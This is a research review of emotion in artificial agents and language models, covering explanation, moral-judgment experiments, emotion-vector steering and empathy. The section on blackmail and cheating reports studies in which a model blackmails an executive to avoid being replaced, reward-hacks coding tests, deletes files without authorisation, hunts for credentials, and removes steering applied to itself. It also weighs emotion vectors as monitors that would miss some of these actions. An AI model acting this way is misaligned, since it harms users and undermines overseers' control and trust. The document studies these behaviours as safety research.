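Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2018) had already built a BDI agent that could explain itself in both ways, described in *Self-explanations of a cognitive agent by citing goals and emotions*. *Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2019) reports their longest test of emotional explanations. Children aged 6 to 14 with type 1 diabetes used a health program with a virtual robot for about three months. The robot asked quiz questions, gave tips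 and suggested tasks, such as watching a video about diabetes. Each child used the program with cognitive explanations, with emotional ones and with none. Surprisingly, the children followed the robot's suggestions more often when it gave no explanation. The researchers found no other effect of explaining.

The trial does not support the idea that emotional explanations motivate people. It is less informative about whether they are good explanations, because the researchers measured what the children did rather than what they understood. A child who learns why the robot is asking her to watch a video may reasonably decide to watch it later.

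An emotional explanation can also mislead if the listener takes the emotion word in its ordinary sense. *The role of emotion in self-explanations by cognitive agents* argues that simulated emotions can help agents explain their behaviour, and Kaptein adds that the simulation should stay close to how people understand emotions. If Max says he would have been ashamed, Mary may expect him to blush, avoid her or try to make amends, but none of these follows from shame that is just a number in a score.

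*No Pizza for You* proposes explaining an agent's choices by its values instead. It argues that a few values can explain decisions in very different situations. Concern for health, for example, can explain both what a person eats and why they walk to the shop. A user who knows the agent's values can predict what it will do next. By this reasoning, Mary learns more from hearing that Max values honesty than from hearing that he would have been ashamed to take this candy. She could still learn from his shame how strongly he holds that value. An experimenter could compare the two explanations by giving each to a different group and asking both groups to predict Max's next choice.

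### Checking that the emotion made a difference

Whichever explanation people prefer, an agent that says it acted from an emotion should be telling the truth, which requires that the emotion made a difference to its choice. A programmer can check this in Max by setting his predicted self-reproach to zero, leaving the other original numbers unchanged, and running the choice again. Max then steals the candy, so shame did stop him in the first run.

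Suppose instead that Mary says yes 95% of the time. Asking then scores 0.76, more than the 0.72 stealing would score without self-reproach. Max still predicts strong self-reproach for stealing, so he would still have been ashamed to steal. But he would have asked even without that prediction, because asking was more likely to get him the candy. If he gives shame as his reason, he takes credit for honesty that didn't affect his decision.

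Removing one emotion at a time can give the wrong answer when either of two emotions would have been enough to determine the choice. In the example where Mary says yes 40% of the time, if Max would also lose a dinner with her by stealing, with an importance of 0.5, he predicts distress of 0.45 as well as self-reproach of 0.99. Stealing scores 0.27 without the self-reproach and −0.27 without the distress. Asking scores 0.32, so he asks in both cases. He steals only if the programmer removes both emotions, so an honest explanation would mention both his distress at losing the dinner and his self-reproach.

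An explanation can pass this check without justifying the decision. The head of department did base the decision about who went to the conference on gratitude, and Carl can accept that and still object to it.

Psychologists still disagree about Julie and Mark partly because nobody can rerun a person's judgement with one feeling removed. Researchers can come closer to doing this with a language model by changing its internal activity and checking whether its choice changes. They cannot rely on the model's written reasoning alone, because an emotion-like state can alter its choice without leaving any sign of emotion in that reasoning.

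## Emotion-like states in language models and their moral choices

Max predicts shame using a formula that a programmer wrote, but nobody wrote such a formula for a language model. During pretraining, the first stage of its training, the model learns to predict text written by people, and it predicts better if it can infer that a character is angry or ashamed. Post-training then teaches it to answer as an assistant. Anthropic suggests that when developers have not specified what the assistant should do, the model may fall back on what it learned about people, including their emotional reactions. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment how emotion affects the model's moral choices. They can change the text it reads or its internal activity while it reads.

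### Emotion words in a moral situation

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) took 4,678 disputed situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and had GPT-5.1 write two new versions of each. For example, someone who buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting from a shelter does it "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other. Seven models rated each version from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable).

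Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what somebody deserves, in groups of four, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, a woman can reasonably expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, but not because she cheated on him. They counted a reversal when adding an emotion led a model to rate the unreasonable claims in a group above the reasonable ones.

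| Model | Shift with positive emotion | Shift with negative emotion | Groups reversed (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |

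Positive emotions usually raised the ratings and negative ones usually lowered them. Smaller models tended to shift more. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and since the steadiest were also the most capable, current models may shift even less. But a small average shift can hide large individual ones. Negative emotions moved Qwen-3-30B's average rating by only 0.15, but its individual shifts varied slightly more than those of Qwen-3-8B and went up about as often as down.

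The emotions in this experiment belong to the person who acts, whereas Wheatley and Haidt used hypnosis to give a feeling to the person who judges. If Max says he took Mary's candy and feels remorse, a model that rates him less harshly may be treating his remorse as information about him, as many people would. Remorse raised the ratings even though it is a negative emotion, and relief, pride and joy sometimes lowered them. These shifts could be good moral judgement, since someone who is proud of cutting off his foster parents may seem callous.

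The shifts are harder to defend for claims about what people deserve, because a woman's anger doesn't affect whether she can expect an anniversary dinner. Some of these reversals may be noise, though, because Saim and Jiang used the hardest cases in the test, and a model may have rated the reasonable and unreasonable claims almost equally to begin with.

Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the same pattern, but they asked only four people. The four rated 100 of the Reddit situations, and their average rating rose by 0.20 with positive emotions and by 0.25 with negative ones. One of them shifted as most of the models did, and two of the models also gave slightly higher ratings with negative emotions. Each person rated all three versions of a situation, and may have noticed that only the emotion had changed. The comparison is too small to establish how people differ from models.

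### Paying to punish unfairness

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison, examined the decision-maker's own emotions. It compared 4,068 language-model agents with 1,159 adults in a punishment game. One player divides 30 points between themselves and someone else. An observer, who has 10 points and no stake in the division, can reduce the divider's earnings to zero by giving up between 0 and 9 points. Before and after deciding, the observer rates how pleasant and how intense their emotion is on separate scales.

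People punished more as the division became more unfair, and less as punishment became more expensive. The models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times those for people for OpenAI's o3-mini, and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. The models' rate of punishment jumped as soon as the division went from 15:15 to 16:14 and then stayed high, as if they were applying a rule against any unequal split.

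The models' reported emotions also matched their choices more closely than people's did. After controlling for cost, the correlation between how pleasant the emotion was and whether the observer punished was −0.19 for people, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.73 for o3-mini. Cost affected the models' choices less than people's, and GPT-3.5 punished more often when punishment cost more. Unlike a person, a model has no use for points, so its willingness to give up 9 of them may be weak evidence of how much it values fairness.

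Liu and colleagues tested whether emotion caused the punishment by running the game again without asking for emotional reports. Both people and models punished less. Asking about emotion increased punishment more in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than in people, and by about the same amount in o3-mini as in people. In a control experiment, people punished less after solving a maths problem on the grid used for emotional reports, which ruled out clicking on a grid as the reason for the extra punishment.

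For the models, this result may have another explanation. Once a model has reported a very unpleasant emotion, the report is part of the text from which it predicts its next words, and punishing fits that text better than letting the matter go. The experiment shows that writing about an emotion can change a model's choice, much as the guilt messages did in DECIDE-SIM, but not whether any emotion-like state existed before the model wrote about it. The four models are also dated, and the two that reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to cost than the other two. Researchers have to examine a model's internal workings to find out what happens before it writes anything.

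### Emotion vectors and steering

A language model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers, which the layers of its network then revise one after another. These numbers are its activations. In April 2026, Anthropic described how it had looked for emotions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "desperate", and had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each word, about 205,000 in all.
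2. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations in each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. A token is a word or piece of a word.
3. For each emotion, they averaged over all its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. The result is a list of numbers called an emotion vector.
4. They removed from each vector the main patterns that also appear in emotionally neutral text.

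The researchers measure an emotion by how far the model's current activations point in the direction of that emotion's vector. The measurements depend on meaning as well as on emotional words. In one example, a user mentions having taken some Tylenol, a painkiller. When the researchers change only the number of milligrams, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose becomes dangerous. In another example, a user asks for help getting young, low-income people with "high-spending behavior" to use a product more, and the "angry" vector becomes active while the model reasons about the request. This resembles the moral awareness that Stark attributes to emotion, but an example chosen for illustration cannot show how often this happens, or whether the model would have missed the problem without that activity.

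To test whether a vector affects behaviour, the researchers steer the model by adding the vector to its activations as it runs:

new activation = *h* + *α* × *L* × *v* / |*v*|

Here *h* is the original activation, *v* is the emotion vector and |*v*| its length, *L* is the average length of activations at that layer, and *α* is the strength of steering. A negative *α* subtracts the emotion.

### Emotion vectors and preferences

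Anthropic first steered the model's preferences. The researchers wrote 64 activities, some appealing, some dull and some harmful, and asked the model to choose one from every pair. They used its choices to calculate an Elo score, the kind used to rate chess players, for each activity. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

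They then measured which vectors became active as the model read each activity. Activities tended to score higher when "blissful" was more active (a correlation of 0.71) and lower when "hostile" was more active (−0.74). To test whether the vectors influenced the choices, they steered the model while it read half of the activities but not the other half. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these shifts would change an activity's chance of beating an evenly matched one from 50% to about 77% with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

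Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with an emotion correlated at 0.85 with how well that emotion had predicted the model's preferences before steering. In other words, emotions that go with liking an activity also tend to increase the liking when researchers add them. The correlation does not mean that emotion accounts for 85% of the model's choices.

The result partly resembles Max's anticipated emotions, in that each option produces a reaction as the model considers it and the model tends to choose the option with the more positive reaction. But a model steered with "blissful" as it reads about formatting tables may represent table formatting as a blissful activity. The steering would then have changed how the model represents the option, and the model might still be choosing by the same standards as before. The steering was also strong. At an *α* of 0.5, the added vector was half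 as long as a typical activation.

### Blackmail and cheating

Anthropic also steered the model in situations where it could do something seriously wrong. In one test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the affair to blackmail the executive in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The released version rarely does this.

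The "desperate" vector was active while the model read the executive's desperate emails. It became active again as the model wrote Alex's response, and peaked when the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail. Zare points out that the model's representations of the current speaker's emotions overlap with those it uses for characters in stories. So the vector may represent the desperation of Alex, a character the model is playing, much as it represents the executive's.

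According to Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, adding the emotion representation for "desperate" raised a language model's rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, and adding the one for "calm" reduced it to zero. Subtracting "calm" produced some extreme responses, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

Two other emotions had less simple effects. Adding a moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Judged only by the blackmail rate, the angrier model would seem to have behaved better. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail. Desperation and nervousness are both unpleasant, but adding one and removing the other had similar effects, so whether an emotion is positive or negative does not determine how it affects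 the model's conduct. Nervousness may have restrained the model, somewhat as predicted self-reproach restrains Max.

In another experiment, the model had to write code for tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. One task was to add up a list of numbers faster than was possible. The model wrote a shortcut that relied on a mathematical property shared by all the test lists and worked only for lists with that property, which researchers call reward hacking. The "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model was reasoning about whether to cheat, and fell once the tests passed. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

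When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model cheated with obvious signs of agitation, such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the model's written reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical. Asking the model for its reasons would not necessarily reveal the influence of "desperate", because it could repeat its technical argument for the shortcut.

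In these two tests, desperation resembles an immediate emotion more than an anticipated one, because it arises from the model's situation, whichever option the model is considering. It is also not a moral emotion. The experiments show that a state like desperation can push a model toward wrongdoing, but not that a state like guilt or shame can hold it back.

### When calm makes a model reckless

Anthropic suggested that developers might reduce cheating by strengthening a model's representations of calm. However, The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* reports that, in the same study, activating "happy", "loving" and "calm" made the model more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with people when it should have corrected them.

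Calm can also make a model more likely to cause damage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model, examines cases in which the model took destructive actions the user had not authorised, such as deleting files or overwriting another developer's work. The researchers cut real transcripts off just before the destructive action, steered an earlier version of the model, and let it continue. Adding the vectors for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while adding those for frustration or paranoia made them less common. Without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active than usual just before the model did something destructive.

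How much the model thinks before acting seems to explain this. It was more likely to notice the risk when it wrote out its reasoning first. Positive emotions made it skip this step more often, and negative ones made it stop and think. A desperate model may therefore blackmail the executive after considering its options, while a relaxed one may delete the files without thinking enough first. Making a model calmer to prevent blackmail might make it more likely to delete files.

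This finding is also relevant to whether Claude's emotion representations reorganise its processing, which Goldenberg and Gross deny. In Mythos Preview, emotion vectors affected how the model reached a decision by changing whether it deliberated before acting. This effect is modest compared with what fear does to a person's body and attention, but it goes beyond adding a term to a score.

The system card also contains some evidence about moral emotions. The researchers used a second network to find recurring patterns, called features, in the model's activations. One feature responds to guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing. It became active when the model, which had no tool for deleting some files, planned to empty them instead. The model went ahead, so something like a representation of guilt can be active without preventing the wrongdoing.

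Strengthening a model's internal signal of risk may prevent wrongdoing. In one episode, the model needed a password-like credential that it did not have, and searched the computer's memory for one. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. Weakening this feature reduced the searching because the model did not consider it and tried ordinary methods. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, but the model often called the task unsafe and refused. In some other episodes, a moderate increase made the wrongdoing more common, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths.

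Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky act and its badness, so a weak signal makes the model consider the act, while a strong one triggers what the researchers call a guilt or refusal response. There is little evidence that this involves emotion. The emotion vectors most similar to the feature were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", but with a similarity of only 0.13, where 1 would mean the same direction. The model could be refusing because it has classified the act as forbidden, as Max does when a violation condition matches.

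Anthropic proposes using emotion vectors as an early warning, so that a spike in desperation would prompt someone to check what the model is doing. In Mythos Preview, however, destructive actions tended to follow positive emotions, so an alarm set for desperation would have missed most of them. The readings also depend on how people address the model. *Fable and Mythos model welfare* reports that a later model, Mythos 5, showed more joy and tranquillity and less sadness and fear when a question began by saying it came from Anthropic's model welfare team. A monitor would therefore have to compare each reading with what is normal in similar conversations.

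### How much word associations explain

All of this depends on whether the vectors encode something like the concept of desperation or only the fact that certain words tend to occur together. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested the simpler possibility with static word vectors, which are lists of numbers that record which other words a word tends to appear near. A word has the same vector wherever it occurs, so "sharp" is no closer to "ache" in "a sharp pain" than in "a sharp suit". Barenholtz represented each story by averaging the vectors of all its words, which discards their order, and did not run the story through a language model.

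Anthropic's stories were not available, so he used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another researcher had produced with the same instructions. Under those instructions, the writer could not name the emotion or use a direct synonym. He built an emotion vector from the averaged words, just as Anthropic had built its vectors from activations, then tested it on stories about new topics.

| What the test used | Chance of ranking a matching story above a non-matching one | Stories assigned to the right emotion out of 12 |
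|---|---|---|
| Vectors built from the words in stories | 84–88% | 41–51% |
| Vectors for the emotion words alone | 75–80% | 28–33% |
| Guessing | 50% | 8% |

Banning the name of the emotion still leaves the words that usually appear with it. In Anthropic's example for "desperate", a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he faces arrest. The association between these words and "desperate" can be learned without understanding his situation. So when a researcher can read an emotion from a model's activations, the model may have only a record of word associations.

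Barenholtz does not claim that language models have nothing more. Averaging words could not produce the Tylenol result, because the two messages differ only in a number. His corpus was also much smaller than Anthropic's, and a smaller model wrote it.

Reading an emotion from a model's activations shows that information about it is present, but the model might never use that information. Steering shows how changing the activations affects the model's behaviour. An average of word vectors has no behaviour to change, so Barenholtz's test could neither reproduce the blackmail results nor provide evidence against them, as he says.

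Steering does not establish what the vector represents, though. Desperate people in stories often run out of time, consider extreme measures and break rules. A vector built from those stories probably captures some of these features too, and they could make blackmail more likely even if the model has no single representation of desperation. An experimenter could check by building another vector from unemotional stories about deadlines and rule-breaking. If it raised the blackmail rate as much as the "desperate" vector does, the emotion would not be needed to explain the result, while a smaller increase would strengthen the case for an emotion concept with its own causal role.

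### Results in other models

Several researchers have looked for emotion vectors in open-weight models, and the best-replicated finding is how the vectors are arranged. In Claude, the 171 vectors differ mainly by how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is, and their positions on this scale correlate at 0.81 with people's ratings of pleasantness. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben et al., 2026) reports correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two much smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

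*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) closely repeated Anthropic's method on the pretrained-only version of Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. The correlation was 0.72 for pleasantness and 0.67 for intensity. The intensity result was almost the same as in Claude, but it appeared only with the full list of emotions and in the later layers, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. Because the model had never been trained to act as an assistant, the results support Anthropic's view that emotion vectors come from pretraining.

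Hollowell's results also support part of Barenholtz's argument. Before the network's first layer, the numbers assigned to individual tokens already gave a correlation of 0.48 for pleasantness, but only 0.18 for intensity. Much of the difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions is therefore in the vocabulary, while the network has to compute an emotion's intensity from the context.

Reading an emotion from a new situation was less reliable. Hollowell gave the model 12 situations that Anthropic had used, such as the death of a user's dog. The expected emotion did not rank first in any of them. After he corrected for some vectors being generally more active than others, it ranked in the top 15 of the 171 emotions in all 12 situations. However, he chose this correction after the first test had failed, and he treats the result only as a clue. He also measured the activations at the end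 of the user's message, where they had been less informative in Claude too.

Steering can change the tone of what even very small models write. Jeong steered nine models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. A separate emotion classifier detected the expected change in 37 of 40 cases. The vectors were cruder than Claude's. In Claude, the vectors for opposite emotions such as joy and sadness point in opposite directions, but those for "happy" and "sad" did not in any of Jeong's models. Strong steering also made some models repeat themselves or write nonsense. The experiments did not test moral choices, and a model can write in a desperate tone without being more likely to cheat.

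*Gemotions* repeated the blackmail test with Gemma4-31B and found a much weaker effect. It reports that the model resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs without steering, 89% with "desperate" added, 82% with "calm" added and 91% with "calm" subtracted. These changes are all in the expected direction, but if there were 100 runs per condition, for example, chance could easily produce differences of 3 or 4 points. The 86% baseline also left little room for desperation to increase the rate. The evidence for the large effect in Claude therefore still comes mainly from Anthropic's own experiments with an early version of one model.

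*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue et al., 2026) reports a more consistent effect from steering 25 open models along a direction built from descriptions of pain. As the steering strength increased, the models completed "I feel" first with words such as "lost" and "lonely", then with "desperate", "shameful" and "a failure", and finally with nonsense. According to Barenholtz, some steered models also chose actions that deleted a user's photos or the model's own weights. Shame appears here as another form of distress, and it did not make the models more careful with other people's property.

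### Choices made after the steering stops

In most of these experiments, researchers steer the model while it reads the options or chooses between them. A human emotion can also affect later choices, as when somebody avoids a place because of what happened there. Anthropic found no persistent emotional state in Claude, whose emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current sentence. But a language model stores some of its earlier computations in a cache and uses them as it writes each new word, so a state that has passed could still affect a later choice.

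Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested this in seven open models in November 2026. Valence is how good or bad a state is. They built a valence vector by subtracting the average activation for passages about distress, frustration, weariness and dread from the average for passages about contentment, absorption in work, relief and serenity. The main experiment then went as follows:

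1. The model "visits" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and writes a few sentences about every visit. There is no steering.
2. The researchers run the same text through the model again. This time they add or subtract the valence vector during the visits to one of the zones, and store the resulting cache.
3. They switch the steering off and ask the model which zone it would like to continue in.
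4. They compare its answer with the answer it gives when it has processed the same text without any steering.

They measure the model's preference as

*m* = log *p*(steered zone) − log *p*(other zone)

where *p* is the probability that the model names that zone. The effect of the hidden state is *m* with the steered cache minus *m* with the unsteered one. Since every word is the same in both cases, the model cannot be reacting to its own gloomy or cheerful descriptions. This removes the problem with the punishment game, where the report of an emotion was there for the model to read.

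In five of the seven models, positive steering made the model prefer the zone and negative steering made it avoid the zone. Stronger steering had a larger effect. Adding random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects, so the result does not come merely from disturbing the model. The other two models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, did not show a robust effect.

Berg and Kaiser also tested OLMo-2-32B at successive stages of its training. The effect was nearly absent after pretraining and still small after the model had learned to imitate good answers. It emerged mainly when developers rewarded the model for producing the better of two answers. Pretraining may therefore supply the representations of emotion, and later training may connect them to choices. If so, developers have more control over how these states affect choices than over whether the states exist.

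The steering marks a zone as good or bad, much as experience marks options in Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis. But the model apparently represents the zone as good or bad for anyone, rather than recording how the model itself fared there. The effect was about as large when the text described another person's visits to the zones, and the steering also changed the model's predictions about which zone a stranger would choose. People generalize in this way too, as when someone who got food poisoning at a restaurant warns friends against it.

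In a further experiment, OLMo-2-32B could use tools to add or remove steering on itself, without being told what the steering did. It often removed negative steering, more often when the steering was stronger, and significantly more often than it removed random vectors. It did not seek out positive steering. Avoiding bad states could make an agent's behavior morally better or worse, since it might escape something like guilt by making amends or by switching the guilt off.

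These results show only that hidden valence can guide a decision, because choosing between two meaningless zones is not a moral choice. A researcher could extend the method to the case of Max and Mary. The model would read neutral descriptions of taking things from people and of asking for them, with negative steering applied only during the descriptions of taking. The researcher would then turn the steering off and have the model decide how to get Mary's candy. If it asked more often than a model that had read the same words unsteered, it would have learned something like an aversion to stealing. The same method might teach the model to steal if the researcher applied the negative steering to the descriptions of asking instead.

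## Empathy between people and artificial agents

An agent that had learned an aversion to stealing could leave Mary's candy alone without considering Mary. Many designers want an agent to consider the people its choices affect, and they usually call this empathy. The word covers three things. When Mary has lost her candy, Max has cognitive empathy if he knows that she is sad, affective empathy if her sadness makes him sad too, and concern if he wants her to be happier. These do not always occur together. For example, a swindler needs to know what people feel, but concern for them would get in his way.

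The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026) warns of the "jingle fallacy", treating different things as the same because they share a name. It quotes the psychologist Mark Davis, who wants anyone who says AI provides empathy to explain which kind they mean. A program has cognitive empathy, in a functional sense, if it predicts people's emotions accurately, and concern if it gives their welfare some weight in its decisions. Affective empathy requires the other person's emotion to change the program's own state as well as its prediction. In *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, Schaich Borg and Read (2024) argue that an AI needs different combinations of these abilities for different jobs, with three medical uses as examples.

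People who favour empathic machines make two separate claims:

- Empathy makes an agent choose better.
- Displayed empathy makes people better off, or makes them trust the agent more.

An artificial agent can express sympathy without taking people's interests into account, and the reverse is also possible. A planning system could weigh everyone's interests and never express sympathy, while a chatbot could express sympathy in every message and still give harmful advice.

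### Predicting how an act will make someone feel

FearNot! is a program that teaches schoolchildren about bullying through animated scenes. Its characters run on FAtiMA, the system in which Battaglino and colleagues later tested their own model. In 2008 Ruth Aylett and Sandy Louchart described an addition to such characters called double appraisal. Ordinarily a character appraises what has already happened. With double appraisal, it also appraises what it might do next:

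1. The character appraises its situation, which produces its own emotions and suggests several possible actions.
2. It imagines that it has carried out one of these actions, and works out what emotion another character would have in response.
3. It repeats this for the remaining actions, compares the predicted emotions, and chooses.

Max would predict that stealing the candy will make Mary angry but asking for it will not. These predictions differ from the admiration and reproach in his original model, which are his own emotions about what other people do.

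Double appraisal gives an agent cognitive empathy but not concern. Aylett and Louchart wanted more dramatic stories, so their characters looked for the action with the greatest emotional impact, whether pleasant or not. A bully can use the same predictions to find the most hurtful remark that a friend uses to avoid it. To make Max kinder, a programmer would have to add Mary's predicted joy to a plan's score and subtract her predicted distress.

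Even a kind Max would make mistakes, because what Mary feels can differ from what is good for her. When he tricks her with a true but misleading warning about the chocolates, she feels grateful, so he should trick her according to double appraisal. A doctor using the same method would have a reason not to tell a patient bad news.

### Adding another agent's reward to one's own

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number that the designer attaches to outcomes. A simple way to give such an agent concern for somebody else is to add that person's reward to its own:

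total reward = own reward + *α* × other's reward

Here *α* is how much the agent cares about the other. At 0 it is selfish, and at 1 it cares about both equally.

Suppose the candy would raise Max's utility by 8 and losing it would lower Mary's by 10. Stealing scores 8 − 10*α* and leaving the candy scores 0, so Max steals unless *α* is at least 0.8. If he is hungrier and the candy is worth 12 to him, he steals even when he cares about Mary as much as himself (*α* = 1). The calculation leaves out the fact that the candy belongs to her. Some utilitarians would accept that result, but a designer who doesn't would also have to give Max a value such as honesty.

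The agent also has to know the other's reward, which it usually cannot observe directly. In 2019 Bart Bussmann, Jacqueline Heinerman and Joel Lehman designed a learning agent that imagines itself in the other's position and estimates how good that position would be by its own standards. This reduced the harm the agent did to others in simple grid worlds. The method suits harms that almost everyone dislikes, such as being run over, but fails when the other's preferences differ from the agent's own.

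For example, Max is deciding whether to spend 3 units of reward on a present for Mary. He loves peanut bars and finds liquorice dull. Mary loves liquorice and is allergic to peanuts. With *α* at 0.5, the choices look like this:

| | No present | Peanut bar | Liquorice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max's own reward | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Mary's reward, as Max imagines it | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Mary's actual reward | 0 | −10 | 8 |
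| Total, using what Max imagines | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Total, using Mary's actual reward | 0 | −8 | 1 |

Max buys the peanut bar and makes Mary ill. A selfish Max would have bought nothing and done no harm. Max starts buying peanut bars once *α*, his degree of concern for Mary, exceeds 0.375, and the price he would pay rises with *α* above that threshold. Caring about Mary therefore improves his choices only if his beliefs about her are accurate enough.

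Max could ask Mary what she likes or infer it from her choices. Her choices can be ambiguous, since she might leave the last piece of liquorice because she dislikes it or because she is saving it for Tom. Still, an agent that tries to find out her preferences will make fewer mistakes than one that assumes she shares its own.

### The case against empathy

Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that empathy improves people's choices. Paul Bloom, in his 2016 book *Against Empathy*, compares it to a spotlight because it makes people care about particular individuals, usually those who are nearby, attractive or similar to themselves, and neglect everyone else. Empathy is also insensitive to numbers, since people may feel more for one named child in a photograph than for thousands of children in a statistic.

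A 1995 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues supports the charge that empathy makes people partial. They told students about Sheri, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness, who was waiting for a treatment that would make her more comfortable. The students could move her up the list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more. About three-quarters of those who had first tried to imagine how Sheri felt moved her up, compared with about a third of those asked to stay objective.

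Jesse Prinz argues that moral judgement does not need empathy. A person can condemn tax evasion without sharing the pain of any particular victim. He also thinks empathy motivates people less than anger or guilt do, and he regards those emotions as better foundations for morality.

Bloom's target is affective empathy. He recommends compassion guided by reason, which is a form of concern, so a designer could accept his argument and still make an agent care about people's good. The innumeracy is also easy to avoid in a program, which can add up everyone's reward:

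total reward = own reward + *α* × (sum of everyone else's rewards)

If comforting a crying child is worth 10 to that child, and vaccinating a hundred other children is worth 10 to each of them, an agent that adds up the benefits gets 10 for comforting and 1,000 for vaccinating. It chooses the vaccinations, even though those children are far away and none of them is crying. However, it counts only the people it knows about. The robot that Balkenius and colleagues propose learns from the faces and voices around it, so it would again favor the people nearby.

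Prinz's alternatives have similar faults. Anger, like empathy, tends to be stronger when the victim is a friend, and guilt about one person can distract from a larger harm to strangers. A defender of empathy can add that impartial concern is of little use without knowledge of what helps each person, as the peanut bar example shows. The case against empathy is therefore strong when an agent must divide something scarce among many people, but much weaker when it must understand one of them. Results from grid worlds and fictional characters are weak evidence that empathy improves artificial agents' choices.

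### How compassionate AI replies seem

There is far more research on displayed empathy, most of it about replies written by language models. According to the Association for Psychological Science, nearly a quarter of American adults and 13% of adolescents have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared replies from a version of GPT-4 with human replies to short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences. In the first two of the four studies, the human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten people recruited online. In the other two, they came from five volunteers at a crisis helpline in Toronto. Across the four studies, 556 participants read the replies in pairs and rated each for compassion from 1 to 5.

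In the first study, the AI replies averaged 4.08 and the human replies 3.50. In the third, the AI replies averaged 4.08 and the crisis volunteers' replies 3.47. The AI's lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones. In the final study, where every reply was labeled with its author, participants still rated the AI replies as more understanding, validating and caring.

These results show that a language model can write what readers recognise as a compassionate message. The participants judged messages to somebody else, so the experiments did not test whether the replies comforted anyone. The crisis volunteers had trained for telephone calls, where they can ask questions and use their voice. In a further comparison, readers rated the volunteers' written replies no higher than those of the people recruited online, so the "expert" replies were an easier standard to meet than the label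 implies.

Mark Thornton offers an explanation based on averaging in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026). When many people guess the weight of a cow, their average is usually closer than most of the individual guesses because their errors cancel out. Similarly, a language model trained on the writing of millions of people may produce a reply without the clumsiness of any one of them. If so, readers are comparing one volunteer's consolation with a blend of many people's, and the result is not evidence that the model cares about the person it addresses.

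### What changes when people know the author

A reply loses some of its value when people believe a machine wrote it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this in nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told half the participants that another person had written theirs. Both groups received the same kind of text, so any difference in their ratings had to come from what they believed about its author.

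When participants thought a person had written the replies, they found them more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study with 272 people and a different language model. The difference in rated empathy was 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original, but both of Zhao's groups still rated the replies highly.

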